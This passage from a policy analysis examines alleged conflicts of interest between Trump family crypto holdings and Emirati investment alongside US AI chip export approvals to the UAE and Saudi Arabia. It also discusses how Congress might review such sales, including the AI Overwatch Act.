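A day later Garcia sent 12 notices telling recipients to preserve records. Some of the notices concerned alleged Trump family conflicts of interest. The recipients included the president's sons and his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, according to CNA's *US Democrats put Trump inner circle on notice over investigations* (2026). Stevenson (2026) pointed out in *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* that such notices do not establish misconduct.

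### The denials

The White House gave the fullest answers in the days after the Journal's report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). Spokesperson Anna Kelly said that Trump acted only in the public's interest and that his children managed the trust holding his assets. "There are no conflicts of interest," she added. White House counsel David Warrington said that Trump took no part in business deals that would bear on his constitutional duties and that he performed those duties ethically. The White House also denied any connection between the Emirati investment and the chip approvals.

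Warrington said that Witkoff complied with government ethics rules and stayed out of official matters that could affect his finances. A person close to Witkoff said he had received briefings on the G42 negotiations as envoy but had not taken part in them. The person also said that Witkoff's children ran World Liberty and that he had "nothing to do with it".

David Wachsman, World Liberty's spokesperson, called any link between the sale and the administration's chip policy "100% false". He said neither Trump nor Witkoff had played a role in the sale or worked for the company since taking office. He also said the company had made the deal to help it grow, and that it was "ridiculous and un-American" to hold the company to a standard that similar private companies did not face.

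Trump said on February 2 that he did not know about the investment: "My sons are handling that." In a November interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its UAE-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). He also said that every president had faced conflicts of interest and that Wall Street firms managed most of his assets through index funds, as Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026) reported. The company and the White House were still denying any conflict on November 26, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

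### Whether a conflict existed

An official has a conflict of interest when a public decision could affect his private interests, whether or not he acts on them. Trump had one by that ordinary definition. He was part-owner of World Liberty, whose other main investor was seeking chips from his administration, and he had a financial reason to keep that investor satisfied. Basis Desk reported that, according to World Liberty's disclosures, a Trump-affiliated entity owns about 38 percent of its holding company and receives 75 percent of the net proceeds from token sales.

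Kelly's answer does not remove the conflict. Trump's children manage the assets in the trust, but he still profits from them. An independent trustee who could sell the assets without telling him would have been a stronger safeguard. Trump's claim that he did not know about the Emirati stake is more relevant to the 2025 decisions. He must have known about it when BIS exempted G42 in July 2026, because reporters had asked him about it by February.

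The evidence on Witkoff is less complete. His August 2025 disclosure shows he still had an interest in World Liberty three months after the Abu Dhabi announcement. If he only received briefings on G42, he had a conflict but may have kept it out of the negotiations. His ethics agreement, the dates he transferred his holdings, and his calendar would show whether he did.

### Whether the money influenced the chip decisions

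The public evidence of influence is circumstantial. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, paid the president's family a large sum, G42 executives joined the family company's board, and the administration then approved chip sales despite earlier intelligence concerns about G42. In their February letter, Kamlager-Dove, Meeks and their colleagues stressed that the administration decided to sell to G42 "only after" Tahnoon made his deals. That order proves little, because Aryam agreed to buy its stake before Trump took office, so any chip decision he made as president had to come later.

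In their June report, the Senate Banking Democrats listed ten decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip decisions, arms sales, a faster review process for foreign investors and the pardon of Binance's founder. Such a list can reveal a pattern, but the staff chose decisions that favored the UAE, and some of them benefited many other countries too. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, for instance, helped dozens of countries with no known stake in World Liberty. The UAE had also announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, which gave the administration a public reason to favor it.

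The July 2026 exemption is harder to explain as part of a general policy, because it applied to the UAE and not to Saudi Arabia. According to RT, Chris McGuire, a former export controls official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Journal that the only explanation was that "the UAE paid for it". American and Emirati officials rejected that claim. BIS had given another reason, the UAE's military help against Iran, which would also explain the special treatment. Without the records of the review, outsiders cannot tell whether that reason came up before or after the decision.

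On June 23, five senior Senate Democrats led by Warren wrote to Republican committee chairmen, asking them to have officials explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026). Testimony would help, but documents from the time would be better evidence. These include BIS's license files, the other departments' views, drafts of the UAE agreement, and messages among Lutnick, Witkoff, White House staff and Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives. The allegation would be much weaker if career officials had independently recommended similar terms for security or commercial reasons, and much stronger if someone had raised World Liberty in a message during the chip talks.

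### Whether anyone broke the law

A conflict of interest can be real without being illegal. The main federal criminal law on such conflicts bars executive branch employees from working on particular matters that affect their own finances. It exempts the president but covers an envoy such as Witkoff. Prosecutors would have to show that he took a substantial part in the G42 decisions and that those decisions had a direct and predictable effect on his interest in World Liberty. A license for G42 does not obviously raise the value of World Liberty, even though the two companies shared an investor.

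Democrats have made a broader constitutional argument. The Foreign Emoluments Clause bars federal officeholders from accepting a present or an "emolument" (a payment or other profit) from a foreign state without Congress's consent. In *H. Res. 1186*, Raskin, Balint and colleagues (2026) argued on April 16, 2026, that any part of the $500 million that reached Trump after his inauguration, or Witkoff after his appointment, plainly violated the clause. They called on both men to hand the money to the Treasury and sell their interests. Kamlager-Dove is among the original sponsors, but Meeks is not. The resolution would express the House's opinion without binding anyone.

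If Aryam paid the second installment during Trump's term, the timing supports Raskin's case. But Sheikh Tahnoon is both a government official and a private investor, so a payment from him is not automatically a payment from the Emirati state. The Trump family also gave up equity in return, and lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary sale at a fair price counts as an emolument. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels during his first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on that question. Bank records, Aryam's ownership papers and an independent valuation of World Liberty in January 2025 would narrow the dispute. If the price was far too high, the excess would look more like a gift.

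Bribery would be the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. The federal bribery statute covers people who have been elected but have not yet taken office, so the January 16 date would not rule out a charge. But a prosecutor would need evidence that someone corruptly gave or sought money in return for an official act. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut spoke in February 2026 of "potentially criminal conduct", but no evidence of such an exchange has become public.

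### Saudi Arabia

The objection is much weaker for the Saudi deals. The investor with a 49 percent stake in World Liberty and the buyer of its $2 billion in stablecoins were both Emirati, and the committee Democrats alleged no Saudi payment in their letters of February and August 2026. The best-documented Saudi tie is indirect. In 2021, the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain agreed to invest $2 billion in the private equity firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. That was four years before the chip deals, and no public evidence connects the two. In November 2025, Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 without any known stake in World Liberty, which suggests that such a stake was not a condition for getting a license.

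## The demand for congressional review

Congress has a set procedure for blocking large sales of American weapons to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but none for blocking sales of AI chips. Meeks has backed a bill that would create one for chip sales to China and other adversaries. He has asked the administration for records and explanations about the Gulf deals, but neither he nor the committee's other Democrats are known to have introduced a bill that would give Congress a vote on large chip sales to the Gulf.

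### How Congress reviews arms sales

The State Department privately tells the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees about a major arms sale 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Committee leaders can ask questions and place a hold if they object. The department usually waits until it has dealt with their concerns, but holds are a custom it can legally ignore.

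Formal notice starts a 30-day review under the Arms Export Control Act. For countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the president must notify Congress of sales of major defense equipment worth at least $14 million, and of other defense goods or services worth at least $50 million. Congress can then pass a joint resolution of disapproval. After ten days, supporters in the Senate can force a vote on taking a resolution out of committee. The act gives House members no such right, so the Foreign Affairs Committee must approve a House resolution first.

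The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He can also skip the review by declaring an emergency, as the administration did for four UAE sales in March 2026.

Members of Congress have filed 127 resolutions of disapproval since 1974, and only one has become law, according to Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). None has blocked a sale, the Congressional Research Service found. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against arms transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. But opposition has sometimes changed a sale. In 1986 President Reagan vetoed a resolution against missiles for Saudi Arabia but took the Stinger missiles out of the package, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding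 the veto.

### What Congress can find out about chip licenses

AI chips come under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which requires no comparable congressional review. The Commerce Department does not have to notify Congress before it licenses a chip sale, and there is no waiting period in which Congress can object. The department already has to notify Congress before it licenses certain exports of semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more.

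ECRA does give Congress access to information. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to hand over license applications and other information it obtains under the act if the chair or ranking member of a responsible committee asks. Meeks has therefore been able to demand the Gulf license files without Republican support. He cannot publish confidential material from them unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret would be against the national interest. The files could show which security conditions Commerce imposed, but they might not show what the White House told Lutnick.

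ECRA also requires the president to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before changing the export regulations, and to explain why. This requirement applied to the July 2026 rule that exempted G42 from the license requirement, but it gave the committees no power to delay the rule. The committees also have less information to request now that G42 no longer has to file license applications.

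Meeks and Warren invoked this power in their December 2025 letter to demand the H200 records. They gave Kessler until January 12 and wanted a briefing before he approved any H200 license, according to Meeks's office. No reply from Commerce has become public.

The committee eventually received detailed licensing data for China. On November 19, 2026, its Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, published records showing that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), attributes the release to Mast's authority under ECRA and mentions no committee vote. It does not specify whether the data came in response to Meeks's request or a later one.

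The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. About 31 percent of the chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer chips may have arrived than were approved. Kessler testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. The Gulf licenses could be just as poor a guide to deliveries, but Mast published nothing about them.

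### The week of May 12, 2025

The week of the Gulf deals showed the difference between the two procedures. The administration overrode Meeks's hold on arms for the UAE and gave formal notice of the sales on May 12. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Meeks said the decision broke with years of practice and undermined Congress's constitutional role. The formal notice allowed him and Jacobs to introduce their resolutions of disapproval three days later.

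Those resolutions could not reach the House floor without the approval of a Republican-controlled committee, but in the Senate, Chris Murphy of Connecticut forced a vote on June 11. He described it as a chance to take a stand against "the corruption of American foreign policy", according to the Congressional Record (2025). Senators rejected his motion on the UAE sale by 39 to 56, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate rejects Democratic resolutions to block Trump’s military deals with Qatar* reported. The effort still gave Democrats a public debate about the president's dealings with the UAE and a record of how each participating senator voted.

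Congress had nothing to vote on in the chip deals. A law modeled on the arms-sale procedure would not have changed that in May, because the two governments were still negotiating and Commerce had no license to submit. Congress would have voted months later, when Commerce was ready to approve particular sales.

Congress may also have missed a chance that week to vote on the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO later said Commerce should have submitted its announcement of the withdrawal to Congress. If it had, members could have tried to overturn the withdrawal by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, though the president could have vetoed that resolution too.

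### The November 2025 licenses under arms-sale rules

The licenses for G42 and Humain were worth an estimated $1 billion, far above the $50 million threshold for arms sales. The administration would have had to start the arms-sale procedure in September to approve them on November 19.

| Stage | Date | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Informal notice | September 10–30 | Meeks places a hold, which the administration can override |
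| Formal notice | October 20 | The 30-day review begins and members can introduce resolutions |
| First possible Senate vote | October 30 | A simple majority can take a resolution out of committee |
| End of review | November 19 | Commerce can issue the licenses unless a resolution has become law |

Review would almost certainly not have stopped the sales. The administration had already overridden Meeks's hold on arms for the UAE that year. In the House, a resolution would have needed help from Republicans on the committee, and a government shutdown kept the House out of session until November 12, while the 30-day review period continues during a recess. If the Senate had divided as it did in June, the resolution would have failed there too. Even if it had passed both chambers, Trump could have vetoed it. Overriding the veto would have taken 67 senators if all 100 voted, 28 more than supported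 Murphy's motion.

The procedure could still have given members some influence over the terms. Committee leaders would have had weeks to ask about security conditions before Commerce decided. Republicans who supported the deals but wanted safeguards, as Moolenaar did, could have used that time to bargain. But a vote would not have properly tested the conflict-of-interest objection, because the public did not learn of Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty until January 2026.

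Requiring notice to Congress only for license applications would also leave out sales to G42, which is now exempt from licensing. To keep large Gulf sales under review, Congress would have to write the license requirement into law or require notice of any sale above a certain size.

### The Democratic bills

Krishnamoorthi introduced the first of the Democratic bills on August 22, 2025, with Ami Bera of California, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs subcommittee for East Asia, according to the South Asian Herald's *Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Bera Introduce Bill to Block Advanced AI Chip Exports* (2025). Their bill, the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would prohibit exports of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Department and then Congress, by joint resolution, approved the sale.

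The bill reverses the arms-sale procedure. Congress could stop a sale by doing nothing, so opponents would not need to overcome a veto. The bill also has no fast-track rules, so a minority of senators could filibuster a resolution of approval. A similar law for the Gulf could have stopped the November 2025 licenses. But the bill applies only to China and to entities controlled by or acting for the Chinese state or Communist Party, and it would expire after three years.

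On December 18, 2025, after Trump decided to let China buy the H200, Meeks and 13 other Democrats introduced the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a bill to ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to "countries of concern". Its second stated purpose is to make it easier to send chips to approved "United States persons" abroad, which could help American cloud companies equip data centers in places such as Abu Dhabi.

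### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced a rival bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require Commerce to send the two responsible committees a copy of each application to sell advanced AI chips to a country of concern, at least 30 days before approving it. Commerce would have to identify the buyer, the number and type of chips and the license conditions, and certify that there were enforceable ways to keep the buyer from helping an adversary's military or intelligence services. Congress could block the license by passing a joint resolution under the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales.

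Before voting on the bill on January 21, 2026, the committee divided the chips into two tiers. The 30-day review would apply to chips such as the H200, while Commerce would have to refuse all licenses for more powerful ones such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), the ban would also cover some less powerful chips if they first went on sale after January 1, 2026, so that companies could not design new products to fall just below the limit.

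The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voting present. Democrats, including Meeks and Kamlager-Dove, came to support the bill after Mast agreed to ban the most advanced chips for at least two years, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Meeks would have preferred to ban the H200 as well. He said the bill still had "robust guardrails" that would delay H200 sales and let Congress review them, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported. He is also a cosponsor, according to FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025).

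The bill would not have given Meeks a vote on the Gulf deals. As introduced, it defined the countries of concern as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Mast's June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dropped Venezuela from the list but would let the secretary of state add countries from Country Group D:5. That group covers countries under American arms embargoes, so it does not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

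Under the bill, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi would need a license because the requirement depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. The requirement would not affect G42, Humain, or a Chinese customer that rented computing power from them.

The bill would make Gulf exports easier for American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips without a license to any country outside D:5, except Hong Kong and Macau, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. The company would have to meet security standards, undergo annual checks and keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States. The July 2026 exemptions already allow some license-free exports to the UAE.

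Adding the UAE and Saudi Arabia to the bill's list of countries of concern would ban them from buying the Blackwell-generation chips that Commerce licensed in November 2025, rather than subject the sales to the kind of review that arms sales get. Congress would need a separate category for partners whose purchases it wanted to examine without cutting them off. The bill might then lose Republican support, since Moolenaar, one of its original sponsors, favored the UAE deal.

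An amendment proposed in June 2026 by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, would require advanced chips exported to any foreign country, including the Gulf states, to have a mechanism for detecting diversion (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment addresses the fear of smuggling but does not provide for a congressional vote.

### Arguments over a congressional vote

Supporters of the AI Overwatch Act argue that advanced chips have military uses and should get the same scrutiny as weapons. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, pointed out that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976. The White House objected that the bill would restrict the president. David Sacks shared and agreed with a post saying that it would limit Trump's ability to position the country against China.

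This objection has some merit in the case of the Gulf deals. The administration negotiated chip sales together with Emirati investment in the United States, and foreign governments may offer less if Congress can undo the deal. But the president's power over exports comes largely from laws that Congress passed under its constitutional authority to regulate foreign commerce. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, noted that the courts have never struck down the arms-sale procedure in its roughly 50 years of use.

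Issa raised a more practical objection, telling the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator." He worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would hold up chip production and suggested moving it to the beginning. An earlier review would also suit members who want to influence a sale, since the most useful part of arms-sale review is the informal stage before formal notice. The AI Overwatch Act has no such stage. Khawam argued that 30 days is too short for Congress to assess a complex transaction, and that informal consultation might not work anyway with an administration that opposes the policy.

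The bill would add delays for Nvidia and AMD and, as new generations of chips came out, close off a Chinese market worth tens of billions of dollars. Some opponents also argue that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. A notice requirement for the Gulf would cost the companies much less than a ban, but buyers might still worry about an objection coming after they had committed money to a data center.

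A 30-day review would be short compared with the waits exporters already report. In a 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, 58 percent of respondents said their license reviews averaged more than 180 days. In April 2026, Meeks and Issa introduced a bill to make BIS decide within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo an audit of its license reviews, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. The committee later approved the bill.

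At that committee meeting, Meeks said Congress "should not be legislating sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements", in a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. This position is in tension with his support for the AI Overwatch Act, which sets numerical limits on chip performance. It is more consistent with a rule that requires Commerce to notify Congress of large sales and leaves the technical standards to BIS.

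### The defense bill and the 2026 election

A Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act followed on April 30, 2026, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Mast tried to attach his text to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. His amendment doubled the review period to 60 days for applications that reached Congress during the summer. A year earlier, after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, lawmakers had dropped a chip-control provision from the defense bill that would have given American buyers priority. On December 3, 2026, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the new bill.

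Democrats won the House in November and will take control in the first week of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hakeem Jeffries in line to be first black US House of Representatives*. In October, The Jewish Press' *Likely Chair of House Foreign Affairs if Democrats Gain Control Pro-Israel* (2026) named Meeks the likely chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. His appointment does not appear to have been announced by early December.

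As chairman, Meeks would have the same right to licensing information he has now, but more ways to use it. He could call Lutnick to a hearing and, with the majority's backing, issue subpoenas for records that ECRA does not cover. The committee's Democrats could vote to publish confidential Gulf license data without Republican help. Meeks could also bring resolutions against UAE arms sales to the House floor, which he could not do from the minority in May 2025.

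Meeks still could not block a chip license. That would take a new law, which would have to pass the Senate and be signed by Trump or enacted over his veto. The AI Overwatch Act and the Democratic bills will lapse in early January if Congress has not passed them, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
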